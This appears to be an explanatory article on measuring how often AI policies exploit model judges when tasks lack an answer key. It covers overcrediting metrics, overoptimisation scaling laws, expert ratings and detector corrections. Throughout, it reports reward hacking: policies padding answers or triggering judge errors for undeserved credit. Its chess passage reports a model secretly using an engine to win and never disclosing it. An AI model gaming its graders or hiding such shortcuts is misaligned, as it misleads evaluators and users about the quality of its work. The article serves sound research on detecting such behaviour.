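# Measuring how often AI systems exploit model judges when there is no answer key

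## What it means to exploit a model judge

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system. Developers use model judges when they have no answer key. A math problem has a final answer and a computer program has a test suite, but essays, medical advice and research proposals have neither, and paying qualified people to read every output is too expensive. The system being graded is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

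Developers can use a model judge's grades as a measurement, for instance to compare two systems, or as the reward in training, where the policy changes in whatever direction raises the grades. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the tasks where developers now train this way. A policy can learn to write answers that earn better grades without being better. Such an answer, or the feature that earns it the undeserved grade, is an exploit. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking or overoptimisation.

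### A medical answer and its grade

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes how a model judge graded one answer to a medical question. A patient with a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The judge worked from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks one by one as met or not met. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer said that guidelines differ between regions but gave no check-up frequency. The judge marked the criterion as met even though the answer never asked for the patient's location.

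Rubrics for training are often long, and language models write many of them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model turns a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as Essential, Optional or Pitfall. The criteria vary widely in what they demand. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a rubric of 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the ages of peak incidence, which is what the questioner wanted to know. Another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", which a policy can satisfy just by including those two words.

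The score is the weight of the criteria marked as met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that the stent rubric has three criteria: the answer gives a check-up frequency (5 points), asks for the patient's location (3 points) and lists symptoms that need urgent care (2 points). An answer that lists the symptoms and remarks on regional differences deserves 2 points out of 10, a score of 0.2. If the judge mistakenly awards the location points too, the answer scores 0.5, the same as an answer that gives only the check-up frequency.

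Reinforcement learning turns this mistake into a change in the policy. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method in this field, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores them all. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the other three answers in the group score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With correct grading, the vague answer scores 0.2, below the average of 0.3, so training discourages it. With the mistaken award, it scores 0.5, above the new average of 0.375, so training encourages it. Fan and Yoon found that removing a single such award can reverse the direction of the update. If the judge makes the same mistake on many questions, the policy learns to remark on things instead of asking about them.

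Best-of-*n* selection is a simpler way to raise the score, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes *n* answers, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This also favours answers that the judge overrates by mistake. If a phrase that fools the judge occurs in one answer out of 500, it will almost never appear among 4 candidates, but it will appear at least once among 1,000 candidates about 86% of the time. If the undeserved points lift an answer with that phrase above the others, the developer keeps it. More training steps or a larger *n* mean more optimisation pressure, the general term for how hard someone has pushed outputs towards a high score.

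### Improvement, error and exploit

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias towards certain features, and noise, but developers see only the total.

Real improvement is a rise in the true quality of the policy's answers. For example, the policy starts to give the check-up schedule, and the judge's score goes up because the answer is better. Much of the early gain in training may be of this kind, so a rising score alone is not evidence of exploits.

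A model judge makes ordinary errors in both directions before any optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap judge, on medical answers from a model that had not yet gone through rubric training. Measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, the judge gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of criteria and withheld deserved credit on 6.8%. Such errors blur a comparison between two systems, but they partly cancel out in an average.

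An exploit is a judging error that a policy has learned through training to trigger. Suppose an untrained policy happens to remark on regional differences and the judge credits it with a question it never asked. This is an ordinary error, but it becomes an exploit if training makes the policy do this regularly because it earns reward, even if the judge hasn't changed. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on answers that a policy has learned to write for it. The errors also stop cancelling out. Yang and colleagues found that after training, almost all of the judge's mistakes gave undeserved credit.

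An answer can improve and exploit the judge at the same time. For example, a policy may add a useful fact along with a boilerplate disclaimer that satisfies a safety criterion but helps nobody. Wang and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for the clear case, in which the bias part grows while the true quality stays flat or falls. The measured rate of exploitation depends on how the chosen definition treats mixed cases.

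A policy can exploit a judge without intending to. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy never learns from the score, but picking the highest-scoring output can still select an exploit. In reinforcement learning, the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the high score. A capable model might also work out what its judge rewards and deliberately write for it. That would be a more worrying kind of exploit, but the undeserved points would look the same in the score.

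### Why these tasks have no answer key

Ground truth is a fact about an output's correctness or quality that does not depend on any judge's opinion. Research, writing and advice contain some ground truth, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a drug dose is safe, but these facts do not establish whether the whole output is good.

One reason is that experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench, a public collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so the disagreement was not due to a few harsh graders. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly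 bad answers and to disagree on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The stent question is missing context in this way, because it doesn't say where the patient lives.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports a similar result. Ten physicians judged whether answers were correct, and their average agreement was about 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent agreement, but their judgments are still far from an answer key.

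*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results, because checking 41,180 rubric criteria by hand would have been slow and its coders had no clinical training. On a sample of 3,000 examples, the model agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on a common measure of agreement). This is fair evidence that the judge works on ordinary answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge works on answers that a policy has optimised against it.

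Finally, a training run needs scores within minutes, but some results appear only later. It may take months to learn whether the patient followed the advice and stayed well, and years to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

Even work with a checkable answer can require judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes their use in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to end in the correct answer. Most research, writing and advice, though, has no final answer to check.

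### How the problem became measurable

Researchers had often seen scores rise while quality fell, but had not measured the effect carefully, because that takes a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a second model. They used reward models, an older type of model judge that reads an answer and returns a single number. They treated one of these, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth and called it the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to act as training judges. Then they optimised policies against the training judges, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* selection, and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

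The training judge's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell.

Gao and colleagues also found that simple formulas describe the gold score. They measured optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original policy. For best-of-*n* selection the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. With the starting score set to zero, the gold score under best-of-*n* is

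*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate of gain, and β governs how quickly the judge's faults reduce it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger training judges had a smaller β, and more training data for the judge also helped.

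The fall in true quality is important because simple noise cannot produce it. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent random noise, choosing high-scoring answers would mean choosing partly for noise. True quality would still rise with the score, but by less. If quality and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, it would rise half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers moving outside the range on which the judge was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the judge learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. They had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments.

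They did not think their models, which date from the GPT-3 generation, could manipulate a judge on purpose, so the curve arose without intent. They warned that the curve might not hold for models that could. The gold model is also only a model, and the experiment cannot detect errors it shares with the training judge, or a difference between the gold model's score and what people want.

Later work has confirmed and extended the result. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how far a model can usefully be optimised against a judge trained on a given number of comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Yang and colleagues have since found the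 same pattern with rubric judges. A stronger judge's score rose, peaked and declined while the training judge's score kept rising.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a gold model that is true by definition, so researchers need other evidence to measure exploits. Qualified people can rate a sample of the outputs, as long as developers keep those ratings out of training. Auditors can examine the highest-scoring outputs, since optimisation pushes exploits towards the top. A different judge, usually a stronger one from another model family, can grade the same outputs, and its disagreements with the training judge point to possible exploits. When advice or research has a real-world result, researchers can wait for that result and compare it with the grade. They can also test how many exploits a detection method catches by using tasks where they know the truth but hide it from both the policy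 and the judge.

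## Deciding what to count

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger published the first formal definition of reward hacking in 2022, but researchers need to make further choices to measure how often it happens. They must decide whether to count whole answers or single grading decisions, what total to divide by, and how to treat mistakes the judge was already making before training. The same set of grades can give an exploit rate of 10% or 70%, depending on these choices.

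### Six measures from one set of grades

Suppose developers train a policy against a rubric judge and then examine 100 of the policy's answers. Each answer has a rubric of five equally weighted criteria, so the training judge makes 500 decisions. A reference judge, which played no part in the training, grades the same answers on the same rubrics. The training judge credits 350 criteria and the reference judge credits 250. Both judges credit 240 of the same criteria.

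The training judge has therefore credited 110 criteria that the reference rejects (overcrediting) and withheld credit from 10 that the reference accepts (undercrediting).

Some measures need more information. Suppose that 80 of the 350 credits are new since the developers' previous check, and the reference rejects 44 of those 80. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 answers contain at least one overcredited criterion, and the judge overcredited 12% of criteria when it graded the untrained policy.

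In the formulas below, *N* is the number of decisions (500), *T* the number of criteria the training judge credits (350), *R* the number the reference credits (250) and *B* the number both credit (240).

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | (*T* − *R*) / *N* | 100/500 = 20 points | How far does the training judge overrate these answers on average? |
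| Overcrediting, share of all criteria | (*T* − *B*) / *N* | 110/500 = 22% | How much of the available credit did the policy get without earning it? |
| Overcrediting, share of credited criteria | (*T* − *B*) / *T* | 110/350 = 31% | When the judge gives credit, how often is it wrong? |
| Rejected share of new credits | new credits the reference rejects / all new credits | 44/80 = 55% | Do the latest gains come from better answers or from the judge's mistakes? |
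| Answers with an exploit | answers with at least one overcredited criterion / all answers | 70/100 = 70% | How likely is it that a given answer has an inflated grade? |
| Rise over the untrained policy | overcrediting now − overcrediting before training | 22% − 12% = 10 points | How much overcrediting did training add? |

All six measures take the reference's verdicts as correct, so any mistakes it makes end up in the results.

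### The gap and the two overcrediting rates

The score gap equals overcrediting minus undercrediting, here 22 − 2 = 20 points. In real data from late in one medical training run by Yang and colleagues, the training judge credited 87.7% of criteria and the reference credited 48.7%. That 39-point gap was 41.5% overcrediting minus 2.5% undercrediting.

The gap is convenient because it needs only two average scores, and it is close to the overcrediting rate when undercrediting is rare. It can mislead when the judges disagree in both directions. If the reference in the example had also credited 350 criteria, with still only 240 credited by both judges, the gap would be zero while overcrediting stayed at 22%.

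The average gap in scores also differs from the share of answers that cause it. Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known fault by adding 0.5 to an answer's score whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In their set-up, the average gap between the faulty and clean scores is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.2 means 40% of the answers contain it.

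Researchers use the term "false-positive rate" with different denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues use it for overcrediting as a share of all criteria, as in their figure of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses it for the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. In the 100-answer example, the reference rejects 250 criteria and the training judge credits 110 of them, so the false-positive rate is 22% in the first sense and 44% in the second.

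Real criteria differ in weight, so a study of how much undeserved reward the policy gained should weight each mistake by the points it was worth. Some rubrics include criteria that describe faults, such as "is overly verbose", and the policy earns those points when the judge marks the fault as absent. If the judge misses a fault, the policy gains undeserved points, but a count of criteria wrongly marked as met would not include that mistake.

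### Counting only new credits

To see what training was teaching the policy at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) 25 training iterations apart. They identified the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three of their reference models reject. They regard this rate as a lower bound because a credit is not counted as exploitation if even one reference model accepts it.

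This measure rises quickly when a policy starts to exploit its judge, but it is a poor guide to the total number of exploits. In the example, it excludes 66 of the 110 overcredited criteria because they are old credits. A policy that learned all its exploits early in training could have a low rate of new ones and still use the old ones in every answer.

The rate also starts well above zero. An answer's wording changes somewhat between checkpoints, so some criteria will switch from rejected to credited without any learning. These are probably borderline criteria, on which judges make more mistakes. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reference models rejected 39% of new credits in the first window, although the judge had overcredited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also plot the change since the first window.

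### Counting whole answers

The share of answers with at least one exploit depends heavily on the length of the rubric, even if the judge is equally unreliable on every criterion. If a judge has a 22% chance of overcrediting each criterion, independently of the others, about 71% of answers with five criteria will contain an overcredited one. With 12 criteria, the average in the medical test set that Yang and colleagues used, the figure is 95%. With 30, the average in their medical training set, it is almost 100%.

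How the errors are spread across answers also matters. If the 110 overcredited criteria in the example all fell in 22 answers, they would suggest that a few answers fool the judge completely, whereas the same number spread over 70 answers would suggest that most grades are mildly inflated. Reporting both the per-criterion and the per-answer rate lets readers tell these cases apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) does this for factual errors, giving both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim.

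OpenAI also warns that it chose the prompts for this test because they tend to provoke errors, so the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. Exploit rates have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues measure how common a shortcut is only among high-scoring answers. Because the shortcut raises the score, it will be more common there than among all answers, so the figure does not estimate the overall rate.

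When the judge gives one verdict per output, the per-answer and per-decision rates are the same. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a model judge comparing each answer to the correct one. Some judges accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket. The researchers counted an output as an exploit if it matched one of 14 known patterns of this kind, a hidden rule-based checker marked it wrong, and the judge accepted it. They could use a hidden checker because the problems had an answer key. Most judged tasks don't have one, so the reference's opinion has to replace the checker.

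### Why the rise is more informative than the level

Suppose the reference judge is too strict about wording and rejects 5% of criteria that the training judge credits and an expert would accept. This adds 5 points to the overcrediting rate. If the error is the same size before and after training, the true rates in the example are 7% and 17% instead of 12% and 22%, but the rise is still 10 points.

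For this reason, Yang and colleagues look only at how their two judges' scores move during training, and don't interpret the size of the gap between them. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores up or down equally, so it cannot make the reference judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises. Lyu and colleagues also measure from the start of training, so that they don't count the judge's initial errors as hacking.

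The argument requires a bias that adds the same amount before and after training, and not every stable fault does this. In the example, suppose that the untrained policy failed to meet 300 of the 500 criteria and that the judge wrongly credited 60 of those, or one in five. After training, the policy fails to meet only 250. If the judge still wrongly credited one in five, overcrediting would have fallen to 50 criteria, or 10% of the total. The actual figure is 110, or 22%, so training added 12 points over what the old error rate would have produced. Subtracting the original 12% from 22% gives only 10 points because the policy's real improvement left the judge fewer chances to make mistakes.

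A bias that depends on the style of the answer is more troublesome. If the reference judge is too strict on answers with bullet points, and training makes the policy use more of them, the judge will reject more criteria and overcrediting will seem to rise even if the answers are no worse. If both judges are too lenient on such answers, the measured rise will be too small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also examined which criteria the training judge overcredited and how the answers had changed, and found template-like answers that satisfied generic criteria. This supports their interpretation but can't rule out a style-dependent bias.

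Dating the start of exploitation also requires a threshold. Lyu and colleagues use the first of two consecutive tests in which a pattern's rate is at least 5 points above its starting value. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds on each run. In one run, where the judge favoured a particular format, the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

### Padding that some readers like

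Calculating how often a system exploits a judge requires deciding whether each case counts as exploitation, and some of those decisions depend on what the task was meant to achieve. Length is a common example, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, but it also has more chances to satisfy a rubric and takes longer to read.

OpenAI now adjusts its scores on HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations, for answer length. It ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how much the score rises with length. Answers of 2,000 characters receive no adjustment. On the hardest subset, the adjustment subtracts 3.92 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

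The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the model KMed-31B leads GPT-5.6-sol on the hardest subset by about 42 to 39 before the adjustment and trails it by 25 to 41 afterward. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol, so it lost about 16 points.

The adjustment reflects how length affected the scores of OpenAI's models on average. It cannot identify which paragraphs of a particular answer are padding, so it does not show that KMed-31B gained 16 points through exploits. A patient may value a full explanation that a cardiologist would skip, so researchers need to specify the intended reader before they count exploits. They can then delete the suspect passage and ask such readers whether the answer is worse without it. If readers disagree, the researchers can report the exploit rate with and without the disputed cases.

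Overcrediting measures also miss padding that exploits the rubric without causing a grading mistake. If the rubric asks for a disclaimer, both judges will correctly credit a useless boilerplate one, so overcrediting is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues count these cases separately by asking judges that have no rubric which answer is better overall. In the rubrics they examined, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, so a policy had a strong incentive to add material.

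### Claims that are true but unsupported

Suppose a criterion for the patient with a stent requires the answer to explain that stopping anti-clotting drugs early can cause a clot in the stent. The answer says only that the patient should not stop these drugs without asking a cardiologist. Everything in the answer is true, but it leaves out the required explanation, so a judge that credits the criterion has overcredited the answer.

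Mahmoud and colleagues count such cases as exploitation. They distinguish answers that make the main claim but omit the required reason or qualification from answers that leave the judge to infer the required claim. Answers of the first kind accounted for 16.6% of the incorrect credits they found. If the proportion were the same in the 100-answer example, excluding these answers would lower overcrediting from 22% to about 18%.

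Whether to count a correct conclusion with missing or faulty support as an exploit depends on the purpose of the study. Someone measuring how often patients receive false information can ignore a missing reason. In research, the grade is usually meant to reflect support as well, since readers cannot check or build on a conclusion without evidence. A correct conclusion with a citation that doesn't support it should therefore count as an exploit if the judge gives credit for the citation.

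Grading instructions can prevent some disputes of this kind. Mahmoud and colleagues told all their judges that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, except for lists introduced by words like "such as". For example, an answer that gives only one of three named measures still meets a criterion asking for ways to save electricity "such as" those three. Because the training judge and the reference models had the same instructions, this rule at least could not produce disagreements between them.

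### Instructions with more than one meaning

The instructions to the policy can also be ambiguous, which can greatly affect the exploit rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine devised. Hoang told Astra, an OpenAI model, that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent and that only a win would score. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human, was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

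Hoang then changed the prompt to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition: the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid tools. Astra read it at the start of each of the 5 runs, never used the engine and lost every game.

Hoang also tested 41 shorter wordings three times each, then ran the five most promising ones another ten times each. When the prompt referred to "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", Astra used the engine in 1 of 10 runs. With a linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in 3 of 10.

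If the definition had made no difference, a split as extreme as 20 of 20 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance about once in 53,000 times. The 0 of 5 result is imprecise, though, because even if Astra still used the engine 45% of the time, five runs without it would occur about one time in 20. The experiment also covers only one model and one game.

Hoang argues that the result weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably regard them as part of its ability. This is plausible, but Astra may instead have understood the original prompt as intended and used the engine anyway, and the definition may have changed its behaviour by drawing attention to the rule. The number of runs with engine use fits both explanations equally well. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

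NIST, the US government's standards agency, said in late 2025 that when the aim is a valid measurement, such cases should be judged by what the evaluator intended, whatever the model understood. This is the right rule for measuring how well Astra plays chess, since 19 wins by an engine are not evidence of Astra's own skill. It is less useful for deciding whether Astra is inclined to break rules, which was the more worrying interpretation of the original test.

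Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objected that a system that needs such precise wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try dozens of prompts and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an AI system for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. On this view, behaviour that disappears under a better prompt still belongs in the count.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes AI agents that sometimes cheat despite instructions not to, even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. It therefore helps to repeat a test with a rule that explicitly forbids the exploit. A model that still uses the exploit has broken the rule, and unclear instructions no longer explain its behavior.

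The chess result also differs from overcrediting in that it involved no model judge and Hoang did not observe any training. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls such behaviour task gaming, meaning cheating on a task described in the prompt. It distinguishes this from exploiting a faulty reward during training, since a model may cheat on a test even if it did not learn to do so from a faulty reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, likewise advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

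Ambiguity is harder to notice in judged work than in a chess game. A user who asks for a "thorough" report may want more evidence or just more pages, and a policy that supplies more pages has exploited the judge only if the user wanted evidence. Researchers can separately report how many outputs go against the evaluator's intent and how many break an explicit instruction. Under the original prompt, all 20 of Astra's outputs went against the evaluator's intent, and none broke an explicit instruction.

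## Using expert ratings kept out of training

Expert ratings kept out of training are usually the best available standard for work that has no answer key, but researchers might be able to collect only a few hundred of them for a policy that has produced many thousands of answers. How much researchers can learn from those ratings depends on how they choose the outputs, what the experts know when they rate them, and what happens to the ratings afterwards.

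### Choosing the outputs and hiding their origin

Researchers start by drawing a random sample from the outputs whose exploit rate they want to know, giving every output the same chance of selection. If the true rate is 22%, a sample of 100 answers estimates it to within about 8 percentage points either way, and a sample of 400 to within about 4. (These are 95% margins, as are the others below.)

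Samples often stop being random for practical reasons. Staff may pick short answers because they are quick to rate, or experts may skip answers they find too technical. If exploits are more common in long, technical answers, the estimate will be too low. Comparing the sample with the full set on length, topic and the training judge's score will reveal many such problems. Choosing high-scoring answers is a good way to find exploits, but it doesn't give the overall rate.

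Measuring how much training raised the rate requires a second sample from the untrained policy, preferably on the same questions. With 100 answers from each policy, a rise from 12% to 22% would typically just miss statistical significance, so detecting even a large effect takes several hundred ratings.

The experts should not see the judge's score or know which model wrote an answer. An expert who sees a score of 0.9 may look for reasons to agree with it, and one who knows that the trained policy wrote an answer may expect it to be better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hid from their raters whether an output came from the model before or after training. They also showed each rater each question only once, because a question is easier the second time.

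Blinding can fail because trained policies often have a recognisable style. Researchers can check for this by asking the experts, after all the rating is done, to guess which answers came from the trained policy. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed. Removing headings and bullet points would hide some of the clues, but if the judge was overrating formatting, it could also remove the exploit.

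### How far experts agree

At least two experts should rate each output independently. With only one, researchers cannot tell an exploit from a personal opinion.

HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, but the rate varied with what they were judging. Borgohain and Mariathas found 30.0% disagreement on criteria about asking for missing context and 19.2% on criteria about hedging. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random in that proportion would still agree in about 65% of cases. Their actual agreement of 77.5% is therefore only about 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

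Experts in law and finance agreed more. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 professional tasks, and their agreement was 0.589 on the same scale. The wording of the criteria may explain part of the difference. Experts wrote the PRBench criteria separately for each task, and were told to make each criterion test one thing and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the mark. The HealthBench figures come from 34 criteria applied across many conversations.

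PRBench also reports 93.9% agreement on the rubrics themselves, which is the share of criteria that an independent expert accepted as valid. Experts can agree that a legal memo should assess the risk of litigation and still disagree about whether a particular memo does so.

Disagreement between experts provides a baseline for overcrediting. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of criteria and neither is stricter than the other, each will credit some criteria that the other rejects, amounting to about 11% of the total. A training judge that overcredits 11% of criteria by one physician's standard may therefore be no more lenient than a second physician. A rate of 22% would be harder to attribute to ordinary disagreement between experts.

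### Time, sources and disputes

Experts need enough time to check an answer, and access to the guidelines, papers or laws that it relies on. An expert who can't open a citation can only judge whether it looks plausible, and a policy may have learned to write plausible citations. Raters who regularly use all the time allowed probably need more. Researchers can test this by having some outputs rated again without a time limit. If many verdicts change from acceptance to rejection, the original ratings missed exploits.

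Researchers should decide how to settle disagreements between experts before they see any ratings. A third expert can decide, or the first two can discuss the case and write down their reasons. Dropping the disputed answers biases the result, because exploits often depend on making a borderline answer look acceptable. In a discussion, a senior expert may overrule a junior one. Researchers can detect this if they keep the original ratings, because the settled verdicts will nearly always match the senior expert's first opinion.

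### Keeping the ratings separate

Expert ratings can influence a policy even if nobody adds them to the training data. Developers might use them to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, or rewrite the judge's instructions until its grades match the experts'. In either case, they have selected the policy or the judge partly for its performance on that sample, so a fresh sample would show a higher exploit rate than the reused one.

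Keeping ratings separate becomes harder over a series of models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI systems on executive decisions, notes that an organisation loses access to its original experts over time and that new evaluators would produce different numbers. A new panel can blindly re-rate some old outputs alongside the new ones. If its ratings of the old outputs differ from the first panel's, the change of experts accounts for at least part of any apparent change in the policy.

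### What experts found in trained research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used experts to check a policy trained entirely on a model judge's grades. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to write research plans. Another model had extracted research goals and rubrics of 10 criteria from published papers. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded each plan against its rubric, which the policy was not shown. In early experiments training had made the plans much longer, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

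Development decisions were made with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and experts were consulted only once, at the end. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained policies for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Question put to the experts | Share preferring the trained policy's plan |
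|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts thus confirmed much of the improvement, though it was modest, with the average overall score rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They also found the trained policy's plans more complicated and somewhat less clear. During training, the judge's marks for cost and effort efficiency had risen while Claude Sonnet 4's had fallen. The experts' view of feasibility supports Claude's marks. This suggests that the policy had gained some undeserved credit for efficiency while its plans improved in other ways, which a single question about overall quality would not have shown.

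Goel and colleagues note that the trained policy won 31 to 2 on goals where the experts were unanimous. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert had independently preferred the trained plan with a probability of 70%, about 34 goals would have been unanimous for it and 3 against. The experts agreed that the trained policy was generally better, but showed little sign of agreeing on which particular plans were better.

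When the experts used the rubrics, they credited 73.8% of criteria for the untrained policy and 79.8% for the trained one. The researchers found the experts generally lenient, accepting a criterion even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. Lenient experts make a judge's overcrediting look smaller than it is, so the experts and the judge should be calibrated on the same worked examples and apply the same standard.

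The experts also evaluated an early version of the policy. The researchers chose the one from step 100 because the training judge's score and Claude's began to diverge at about step 120, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. The 70% result therefore doesn't show what experts would have thought of a policy trained for longer.

### Correcting a cheap detector

Researchers can combine a few hundred expert ratings with an automated detector that checks every output. The detector might be a model prompted to look for unsupported claims, or a rule that flags boilerplate. It will miss some exploits and flag some honest outputs, so the share it flags is not the exploit rate. If experts rate some of the same outputs, researchers can estimate the detector's sensitivity (the share of real exploits it flags) and specificity (the share of honest outputs it leaves unflagged).

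Let *r* be the true exploit rate, *f* the share of outputs flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged outputs consist of the exploits that the detector catches and the honest outputs that it flags by mistake:

*f* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms with *r* gives

*f* = *r*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

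In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges.

Suppose the detector flags 18% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated exploit rate is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.55, or 23.6%. As a check, if 236 of 1,000 outputs are exploits, the detector catches 60% of them, about 142, and wrongly flags 5% of the 764 honest outputs, about 38. That makes 180 flagged outputs, or 18%.

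Dividing by 0.55 also multiplies the uncertainty in the flagged rate by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With 2,000 outputs, a margin of error of 1.7 points on the flagged rate becomes 3.1 points on the corrected rate. The real margin is wider because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If experts rated only 100 random outputs, they would find about 24 exploits, too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40, which gives a corrected rate of 37%, to 0.80, which gives 17%.

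The formula doesn't work when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. Such a detector is no better than chance. The estimate can also be negative. If this detector flagged only 4% of outputs, fewer than the 5% it should flag by mistake when there are no exploits, the formula would give about −2%. A negative estimate usually means that the exploit rate is close to zero or that the specificity estimate is wrong.

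A detector may not improve the estimate, since a random sample of expert ratings already provides one. Suppose experts rate 400 randomly chosen outputs and the true exploit rate is 23.6%. An estimate from their ratings alone has a margin of error of about 4.2 points. If researchers instead use the ratings only to measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and then apply the formula to an unlimited number of outputs labeled by the detector, the margin rises to about 5.4 points.

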